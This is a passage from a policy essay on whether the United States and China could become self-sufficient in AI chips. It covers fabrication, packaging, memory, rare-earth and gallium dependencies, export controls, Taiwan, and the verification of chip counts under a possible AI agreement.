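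Self-sufficiency is harder to achieve with new data. Over the next two years or so, a Chinese developer without foreign data would need up-to-date text, hard problems with reliable answers, and a teacher model at least as good as its best competitor's. It could get the text and problems at home, at some cost. Losing American models as teachers would probably hurt more, though it is hard to say how much more. Some Chinese companies delayed models in November after OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder, but new American chip rules arrived the same month, and either or both could have caused the delays.

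Neither country can be completely independent. Since late 2022, people around the world have been posting chatbots' answers in web pages, code and school essays, mostly without saying where they came from. A Chinese company that never sent Claude a question would still train on some of its answers, and Anthropic's next model will probably train on a few of DeepSeek's.

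## What the United States depends on others for

American AI companies need foreign factories to make any of their best chips, though they could manage for years without new foreign text. Nvidia designs most of those chips but owns no factory that fabricates them. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company's supply chain is "mainly concentrated in Asia".

A modest, specific claim of American self-sufficiency might be that the United States could make a million AI chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell in the year after losing all foreign supplies. As of December 2026, the number it could make is probably close to zero, even though a factory in Arizona already fabricates Blackwell processors in volume.

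### From California to Texas by way of Taiwan

Nvidia's engineers in Santa Clara, California, use software from two other Californian firms, Synopsys and Cadence, to design the Blackwell Ultra, the AI chip in Nvidia's GB300 systems. They send the finished design to TSMC, which uses Dutch lithography machines to print it on silicon wafers. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan and some in Phoenix.

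The processors from Phoenix then leave the country. James (2026) found in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* that every Blackwell die made in Arizona still crossed the Pacific for packaging. In Taiwan, TSMC mounts two dies on a shared base with eight stacks of HBM, many of them from SK Hynix in South Korea. The finished chip may then fly to Fort Worth, Texas, where NVIDIA says the Taiwanese company Wistron has opened a plant that mounts such chips on boards. From there it goes into a rack and then a data centre.

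A chip designed in California and fabricated in Arizona for a data centre in Texas therefore crosses the Pacific twice.

| Step | Where it mostly happens | American production in December 2026 | Next official date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | Yes | |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Some parts, including light sources | None for a complete machine |
| Processor fabrication | Taiwan | Yes, one generation behind Nvidia's newest chips | 3-nanometre generation in the second half of 2027 |
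| HBM | South Korea | None | Packaging only, in the second half of 2029 |
| AI chip packaging | Taiwan | None for Blackwell | Early 2028 |
| Boards and servers | Taiwan, Mexico | Yes, and growing | |

### The Dutch machines

No American company is close to offering a complete replacement for ASML's EUV machines. In December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to put up to $150 million into xLight, a start-up that wants to make EUV light with a particle accelerator, but xLight is designing its light source to work with ASML's machines.

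ASML depends on the United States too, because it makes its EUV light sources in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013. The mirrors and the lasers that drive the light source come from Germany. The United States could stop ASML's production about as easily as the Netherlands could stop TSMC's expansion in Arizona, which is one reason Washington has been able to press the Dutch government to restrict sales to China.

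As with the foreign machines in Chinese factories, an end to ASML's deliveries would stop new factories well before it closed existing ones.

### How far TSMC has moved

TSMC's first Arizona factory has used a 4-nanometre-generation process since late 2024, with yields similar to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. When TSMC announced the project in 2020, many people doubted that its US yields could match those in Taiwan.

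Nvidia's new Rubin chips use the 3-nanometre generation. TSMC began mass-producing that generation in Taiwan in December 2022 and plans to do so in Arizona in the second half of 2027, nearly five years later. The Arizona building was ready in 2025, but according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), TSMC still has to install equipment and get the line working consistently, and customers have to test their designs on it.

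The delay may shrink with the next generation. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that equipment would start arriving at the second factory in the last quarter of 2026 and at the third in September 2027. If both take equally long to start production once the equipment arrives, the third could start making 2-nanometre-generation chips in 2028, about three years after Taiwan. TSMC is officially more cautious and aims for volume production by the end of the decade.

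Apple says the Arizona factory is making more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. Those chips are for phones, tablets and watches, so the figure doesn't show how many AI processors the factory could make.

The sums are also easy to misread. When TSMC started building its fifth factory on 4 December, President Trump put the company's Arizona investment at $365 billion. TSMC told Reuters the figure was still $265 billion, which already included the $100 billion it had added in July. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) says the $265 billion will pay for 12 facilities, including packaging plants, but gives no completion date.

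Officials have set several targets for the result:

| Who set it | When | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo | February 2024 | 20% of the world's most advanced processors made in the United States by 2030 |
| Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | January 2026 | 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain moved to the United States |
| TSMC, as reported by Phoenix | July 2026 | About 30% of the company's 2-nanometre and newer capacity in Arizona, once it finishes the announced factories |

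Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said in February 2026 that Lutnick's 40% was impossible. TSMC's 30% is more believable because it refers to particular factories. If TSMC kept making about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, reaching 30% would put about 27% of world production of those chips in Arizona. But TSMC's figure has no date, so nobody can say whether Raimondo's target is on course.

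### The missing packaging

Without an American plant to package them, AI chips made in Arizona could not be finished in the United States. In 2020 TSMC planned for its first Arizona factory to process 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer has room for about 60 Blackwell dies, and if 60% were usable, it would supply 18 two-die chips. If half of the factory's wafers carried these dies, it could by a rough calculation support about 2.2 million AI chips a year, more than a third of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

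Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant in Arizona that should be the first to reduce US dependence on foreign chip packaging. In October 2025 it said production would begin in early 2028. Nvidia has since agreed to pay $1.5 billion in advance to help expand the plant, according to *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026), and TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor in June. In September Amkor raised its planned investment to about $12 billion. Customers had already committed to more capacity than the first phase will have, so the company plans a second phase that would nearly triple the total space by the end of 2029.

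TSMC began early construction work on its own packaging plant in Arizona in 2026. But it is also expanding in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes former sugarcane fields becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases. Taiwan's share of packaging could therefore stay very high even if every American plant opens on time.

### Memory and Intel

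James found that American factories made no HBM in mid-2026. SK Hynix broke ground on a $4 billion plant in Indiana in August, and its chief executive promised "the first 'Made in USA' HBM products". But the memory dies will come from South Korea, and the plant will package them, as Chen (2026) points out in *SK Hynix breaks ground on US$4 billion Indiana plant*. Mass production should start in the second half of 2029, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix breaks ground on $4 billion packaging facility in Indiana* (2026). That is a year later than SK Hynix originally planned.

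Micron is the only American company that makes HBM, and it makes it in Asia. In December 2025 it said that a new factory in Idaho would produce its first memory wafers in mid-2027. Micron also wants to package HBM in the United States, but a factory that makes ordinary memory cannot necessarily supply HBM, as CXMT has found.

Intel comes closest to an all-American alternative to TSMC. It started volume production of its most advanced process, 18A, in Arizona in late 2025 and has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion the following month.

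Intel has lacked large outside customers. Nvidia named TSMC and Samsung as its foundries in its annual report, but not Intel. Moving a chip to another company's manufacturing process means redesigning much of it and testing it again, which usually takes more than a year, so Intel's factories would be little help in the first months of a crisis. Intel also bought its EUV machines from ASML, like every other chipmaker that uses them. Its planned factories in Ohio would add capacity, but in February 2025 the company delayed the opening of the first to 2030 or 2031.

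### Metals from China

Apart from the open-weight models in some American products, what American AI needs from China is mostly metals and electrical equipment.

Gallium is the most extreme case. China produces about 99% of the world's newly refined gallium, and the United States has refined none from ore since the 1980s. Data centres use gallium compounds in power supplies and in the lasers that send data between racks, although AI processors are made of silicon. Germanium is used in optical fibre.

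Yet American companies use only roughly 20 tonnes of gallium a year, which would fit in a single lorry, so a stockpile is a cheap defence. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. China banned exports of both metals to the United States from December 2024 to November 2025. Prices rose, but American chip factories kept running.

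Rare earths, most of which China refines, are harder to replace because chipmakers need several of them in specialised forms. The motors that position wafers contain powerful magnets, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep them working at high temperatures. Engineers coat the inside of etching machines with yttrium oxide because the plasma that cuts patterns into chips would otherwise erode the walls.

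In July 2025 the US Defence Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The company plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028.

### How the October 2025 rules reached chipmaking

In October 2025, China extended its rare-earth controls to five more elements, probably in reaction to an American trade restriction. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) lists them as holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium.

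Under the 0.1% threshold for foreign-made goods, a German company exporting a $10,000 motor would have needed a Chinese licence if the motor contained $10 worth of controlled Chinese rare earths. China would have reviewed case by case any goods for making processors of the 14-nanometre generation or better, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment and materials for either. These reviews could have affected TSMC, Samsung, Intel and ASML.

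The rule on foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended it in November, so nobody knows how strictly officials would have applied it. It would have been difficult to enforce because a magnet may pass through four companies before it reaches a chip factory, and few of them know where the metal came from. China could have relied on companies' fear of losing supplies to make them find out, much as the United States does with its own controls on foreign-made chips.

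On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension of new rare earth controls was due to expire, China's Commerce Ministry extended it to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China has separately suspended its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, but still forbids exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

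China never suspended the licence requirements it introduced in April 2025 for seven other rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. These are the ones chipmakers need most. Chinese officials could slow down a chip factory today by taking longer to process licence applications. Press coverage has concentrated on the October rules because they were so broad.

### Batteries and transformers

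Data centres use batteries as backup and, increasingly, to steady their demand for power. When tens of thousands of chips finish a training step together and pause to exchange results, their power use drops and then jumps back within seconds. Batteries can absorb these swings, which can otherwise disturb the local grid.

The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that China made more than three quarters of the world's batteries. China makes nearly all lithium iron phosphate batteries, which are cheap, long-lasting and well suited to the grid. Its October 2025 controls also covered some battery materials and technology, and it suspended those too. American production is growing, partly through South Korean companies such as LG, which began making lithium iron phosphate batteries in Michigan in 2025. Those factories still buy many of their materials from China.

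Transformers change the voltage of electricity on its way from a power station to a data centre. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in August 2025 that imports would provide about 80% of America's power transformers that year, and that supply would still fall 30% short of demand. Buyers were waiting more than two years for the largest ones.

The United States gets its largest power transformers mainly from Mexico, South Korea and Europe, although people often count them as another dependence on China. They are in short supply because manufacturers everywhere have more orders than they can fill. An American buyer who gave up Chinese transformers would have to wait longer for one from another country.

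An electrical transformer can last for decades and a grid battery for ten years or more. If China stopped selling both, existing American data centres would keep running, but new ones would be delayed.

### What a fully domestic chain would cost

The best-known estimate of the cost of self-sufficiency comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. They calculated that the United States would have to invest an extra $350 to $420 billion to supply all its own chips at 2019 levels of demand. If every major region did the same, the total would be about $1 trillion and chips would cost 35% to 65% more.

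The American figure is now much too low. World chip sales have roughly doubled since 2019, and AI chips need the most expensive factories. TSMC's $265 billion is 63% to 76% of the estimate. It would pay for 12 facilities from one company, but no HBM or lithography machines. Nobody seems to have published an equally detailed estimate since the AI boom began. A trillion dollars for the United States alone is plausible, but that is a guess.

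An American rival to ASML would also need time, however much money it had. ASML and its partners took about two decades to turn a laboratory prototype for EUV lithography into a machine that factories could rely on, and the rival would start without their experience.

### Are allies enough?

The Boston Consulting Group and the chip association used their estimate to argue against full self-sufficiency. Companies in different countries specialise and sell to the whole world, so every country gets better and cheaper chips than it could make alone. They think the United States needs enough domestic production to cover the most dangerous gaps and can leave the rest to friendly countries. The association's members benefit from this conclusion because they profit from both open trade and factory subsidies, but the economic reasoning is sound.

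Allies sometimes restrict exports to each other, however. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its controls on three chemicals that South Korea's chipmakers needed. A supplier in an allied country may also depend on China. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese packaging plant. Carmakers in Europe and Japan soon ran short, although many of the chips had been made in Europe and sent to China for packaging.

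The allied system can handle most disruptions fairly well, though a blockade of Taiwan would be much harder to withstand. A fire at one memory plant or a dispute with the Dutch government would raise prices and cause delays, but Samsung and Micron could replace some of the lost HBM, and Dutch machines already installed would keep running.

A naval blockade would threaten Taiwan's chip supply more by cutting off fuel than by stopping exports, because chips leave by air and the planes might still get through. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy and generates almost half of its electricity from natural gas. For *Lights Out?* (2025), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade. If nothing got through, the island's gas would run out in about ten days and its coal in seven weeks. The government would have to choose between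 powering homes and powering factories, including those of TSMC, the country's largest electricity user.

A blockade lasting a few weeks would be painful but bearable for American AI companies. Chips already in transit would still arrive, and data centres would run as before. After several months, the supply of new Nvidia chips would fall to what the rest of the alliance could produce.

Without access to Taiwan, the United States could probably still get some AI processors. The Phoenix factory could keep fabricating Blackwell processors for as long as it could operate without help from TSMC's engineers in Taiwan. Packaging companies in South Korea might learn to assemble them within months, and SK Hynix could supply the memory, because it makes every part of the type that Blackwell uses. Rubin would be unavailable, because its processors come only from Taiwan. So does the bottom layer of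 SK Hynix's newer HBM4 memory, which TSMC fabricates.

With allied help, the United States could probably make a reduced number of older chips after losing Taiwan's supply, but it could not yet do so alone. The most urgent need is domestic packaging. Amkor's $12 billion campus would cost about 3% of the 2021 estimate for a complete domestic supply chain. With it, processors made in Phoenix could be packaged into finished chips in Arizona, provided that Korean memory still arrived.

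## What self-sufficiency would change in the rivalry

A country that can make its own AI chips is harder to coerce, but it has less to lose from a quarrel. Neither the United States nor China can do this yet, and both are spending heavily to change that. Experts disagree about whether self-sufficiency would calm the rivalry or make it more dangerous, and much of their disagreement is over a few premises.

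### Do export controls backfire?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia is the best-known critic of American chip controls. The critics' argument, as Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes it, is that tighter controls would only speed up China's progress towards self-reliance. This is a good reason to drop the controls only if they make Chinese buyers want domestic chips, the extra orders make Chinese suppliers better, and the improvement is worth more to China than the chips it loses.

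The effect of export controls on demand is well documented. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes how the Chinese memory maker YMTC began removing American suppliers in 2019, with more than 800 people working on it full time, because it feared future controls, though no significant ones applied to it yet. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reports that after the rule on rented chips in November 2026, leading Chinese model developers indicated that they would adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster, and shares in several chip suppliers rose by their daily limit. Some of this is only investors' hope. One fund manager cited expectations that Huawei's capacity could reach several hundred thousand Ascend chips a month, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 works out at about 125,000 a month.

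But demand for Chinese chips comes from Beijing as well as from the controls. Liu (2026), in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms*, reports that the government has been pressing AI companies directly to buy them. Beijing's push for self-sufficiency is also older than the controls. In 2015, three years before the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE, Chinese planners wanted domestic immersion lithography machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030.

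It is harder to judge whether demand has turned into better technology. Chinese immersion machines went into mass production in July 2026, at least a year and a half behind the 2015 schedule. The controls may have shortened the delay, but they also cut off some foreign help. Until October 2022, foreign equipment companies could help Chinese factories install and run advanced machines, and industry sources told CSIS that the companies sometimes did research for the factories too. China made faster progress in solar cells and electric cars, where the United States applied no such controls.

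The figures for chipmaking equipment support the critics more. CSIS found that Chinese firms supplied 9.6% of the equipment bought in China in 2023, while others put it at 15%. By 2025, their share of newly installed equipment was about 35%. Differences in method probably don't explain the whole rise. CSIS has published both views, and its *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* calls faster adoption of domestic products the controls' "principal effect".

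Suppose the critics are right about that. The controls could still be worth having, because China has to do without foreign computing power in the meantime. Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use:

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
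| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If strict controls were the only reason Chinese production grew fast, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. But in 2027 it would be twelvefold under strict enforcement and sevenfold under the looser policy. The controls would therefore have given the United States a bigger lead for a few years, but left China more independent afterwards.

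Accepting a more independent China in exchange for a larger US lead is a good trade if the next few years matter most, as they would for anyone who thinks, as Anthropic does, that AI may soon build better AI with little human help. It is a bad trade for anyone who expects slow, steady progress. But loosening the controls might not keep Chinese production slow, so Washington could give up the larger lead and still face a more independent China. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026) concluded that sales of Nvidia's H200 were unlikely to deter Beijing from pursuing local production.

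### Does mutual dependence restrain both sides?

Optimists about trade argue that countries have good reason not to fight when they need each other. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that global networks make countries vulnerable to each other, which makes coercion less useful.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, replied that as networks grow, most of their traffic tends to pass through a few hubs. Banks, for example, join the payment system that other banks already use. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

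To use a network against other countries, a state also needs the right laws and agencies. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could both monitor financial messages and cut countries off from the messaging system. On the internet, Washington could monitor traffic but had no domestic institutions for shutting other countries out. American chip controls use the chokepoint effect, which means denying other countries access to a network's hubs, in this case Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

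A country needs more than a large market share to have a chokepoint. In *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026), Fishman sets three conditions: one country or a close alliance dominates the market, buyers can't find substitutes quickly, and a cut-off hurts the target much more than the country imposing it. China supplied about three quarters of America's imported medical masks in early 2020, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Refined rare earths take far longer to replace. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024, and Fishman cites an official American estimate that losing 30% of the supply of neodymium, one of the rare earths, would cost the United States over $600 billion. The estimate looks high compared with the same agency's estimate for gallium and germanium, but even a tenth of it would be many times what China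 stood to lose.

Each side can now hurt the other badly. Farrell told *The New York Times* that they were "in a much more delicate stage of mutual interdependence". This has made them somewhat more careful. They suspended their most sweeping restrictions within weeks in 2025, and after the November 2026 rule China extended its pause on mineral curbs instead of retaliating. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) gives another possible reason for China's restraint, that Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027. Smaller restrictions continued during the truce. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China put 10 American firms on its export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement.

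Dependence seems to have limited how much the two governments harm each other, but it has also made both look for ways to reduce it. Private companies are doing the same. The Signal's *An age of coercion* (2026) reports that after China's rare-earth controls, one in three European firms surveyed in China wanted to find suppliers elsewhere.

A little diversification goes a long way. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, show that a dominant supplier's power rises steeply as its share approaches 100%. In the standard kind of production model they use for their measurements, losing a supplier with a share s of an input multiplies the buyer's cost for that input by

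(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily the buyer can switch to something else. If σ is 3, losing a supplier with a 95% share multiplies the cost by 4.5. At 85% the figure is 2.6, and at 50% it is 1.4. Moving the first tenth of one's purchases elsewhere therefore removes more than half of the damage.

This helps a government that wants protection without giving up trade, but a few new refineries or packaging plants could also remove much of the mutual fear that others rely on to keep the peace. The most dangerous period may be when only one country has ended its dependence.

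### Taiwan's factories

People sometimes call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield" because they think China's need for the island's chips gives Beijing a reason to avoid a war that would stop production. A self-sufficient China would no longer have that reason to avoid war.

The first premise is already weak for AI chips. Huawei now gets its processors from SMIC, and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have already smuggled in or rented would keep working. If Taiwan's factories closed tomorrow, Huawei could continue making most of its chips, while Nvidia would lose most of its output, which is about 26 times as large as Huawei's. China would also lose many of the chips it needs for phones and computers, but the United States has more to lose in AI.

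It is also unclear whether China's need for Taiwanese chips has deterred it from invading Taiwan. The People's Republic has claimed the island since 1949 and had not invaded by 1987, when TSMC was founded. Making its own chips would remove one reason not to invade, but China would still have to cross a hundred miles of sea, possibly fight the American navy, and risk losing its export markets and oil imports.

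Taiwan's chip factories would probably not be a very useful prize for China, because they need foreign parts, software and engineers, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its machines there remotely. More worryingly, China could gain from closing the factories without capturing them, because the United States would lose more. China would have less reason to do this as packaging and fabrication moved to Arizona. But the United States might also be less willing to defend Taiwan if it no longer needed the island's chips, so American self-sufficiency could raise or lower the risk.

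Fishman points out that Washington can't use chips both to deter an invasion and to weaken China beforehand. Deterrence would mean letting China come to depend on American technology and threatening to cut it off on the day of an attack, while weakening China's forces would mean cutting off the technology now. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's hope of getting China "addicted" to American chips fits the goal of deterrence. But the threat works only if Beijing trusts that the supply will continue in peacetime, and after four years of changing rules it has little reason to.

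The argument about Taiwan is therefore more convincing about the harm a conflict would do than about whether China wants one. Self-sufficiency would somewhat reduce the harm of a war to China, but nobody has shown that the prospect of losing chip supplies would determine whether China starts one.

### Counting chips for an agreement

If the two countries ever agreed to limit AI, each would want to know how many chips the other had. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into monitoring the chips in declared data centres, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies make them and their memory. Inspectors could follow every chip from TSMC's factories to a data centre.

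A Chinese supply chain with its own machines, foundries and memory would bypass those companies. Foreign governments would then know less about China's output, and an agreement would be harder to check.

Inspectors could visit chip factories in Shanghai as well as Taiwan. China's advanced chip industry is also concentrated in a few companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can secretly build a factory for leading AI chips today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists what inspectors could use inside a factory, including cameras, interviews with employees, stock audits and records of each component transfer. But if China became self-sufficient, Washington would lose the ability to check without China's consent (the panopticon effect). China can't monitor American supplies this way, so it would presumably insist on inspections in both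 countries anyway.

Chips made before an agreement are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific companies and attribute the rest less precisely. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If China omitted a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output from its declaration, those chips would fill about nine sites of that size. Each further year of production without shared records increases the number of chips inspectors might miss.

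Verification is already difficult with shared suppliers. Epoch AI's high estimate of the number of smuggled chips is more than five times its low estimate, although nearly all of the chips came from companies that Washington can question. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would therefore also use intelligence work and whistleblowers, partly to catch state projects that get chips through unofficial channels. Separate supply chains make verification harder, but a refusal to allow inspections would make it much harder still.

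### Two cautious states

Imagine two states that want only to keep their factories supplied, not to be ahead. State A makes all the world's chipmaking machines, and State B refines all the metals that chipmakers need. Each uses 100,000 AI chips a year.

| Step | What happens | The real reason | What the other state sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A buys three years' supply of metals | B might stop selling | A is getting ready for a conflict |
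| 2 | B requires licences for metal exports | It wants something to withhold if A stops selling machines | B is threatening A's factories |
| 3 | A requires licences for machine exports | It wants something to withhold in return | A is trying to hold B back |
| 4 | B develops its own machines and builds factories for 130,000 chips a year | Some of the factories may fail | B wants to overtake A |
| 5 | A opens refineries and rushes out a better machine | B must go on needing something from A | A was racing all along |

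A security dilemma arises between steps 4 and 5, in which one state feels threatened by the other's factories rather than its missiles. A felt safe partly because B needed its machines. Once B can do without them, A loses that protection, even though B has done nothing to harm it. A has to stay ahead to be needed again, so a state that cared only about supply now has a reason to race.

Clayton and colleagues reach a similar result for one dominant country and many smaller ones. Each smaller country protects itself, ignores the cost to the others, and destroys too much of the gain from trade. The dominant country can do better by binding itself to use less coercion, because the others then have less reason to leave its network. In the example, A could promise before step 3 never to withhold machines, but it would have to make B believe the promise.

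Quantity is a good place for an outside observer to start. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) uses an economic model to find a target for surplus production that prevents coercion while restricting trade as little as possible. B's spare 30,000 chips might be within such a target, but 300,000 would need another explanation, such as exports. It would be even more suspicious if B raised its target whenever A's output rose, with no change in B's own needs.

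A state's willingness to lift its export restrictions is also evidence of whether it is racing. A state that wants secure supplies should be glad to lift them in exchange for a reliable promise of supply, whereas a state that wants a lead should refuse. The restrictions alone don't prove that a state is racing, since both states in the example imposed them. The October 2025 truce looks like a bargain for secure supplies. The original American chip controls look more like an attempt to keep a lead. Fishman quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, saying that the aim was "as large of a lead as possible". President Trump's sale of H200s for a share of the revenue fits neither pattern very well.

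China's plans are mixed by the same standard. A cautious state would want material reserves and backup factories, but security of supply does not require the "leading or co-leading position globally" that the plans also seek.

The test is hardest to apply when AI itself has military uses. A government may then decide that it isn't safe unless it has as much computing power as its rival, so the amount it thinks it needs will rise with every data centre the rival builds. Unlike a target of matching Nvidia's output, the 80% self-sufficiency that Chinese chip executives proposed for 2030 avoids this problem, because it is a share of China's own demand.
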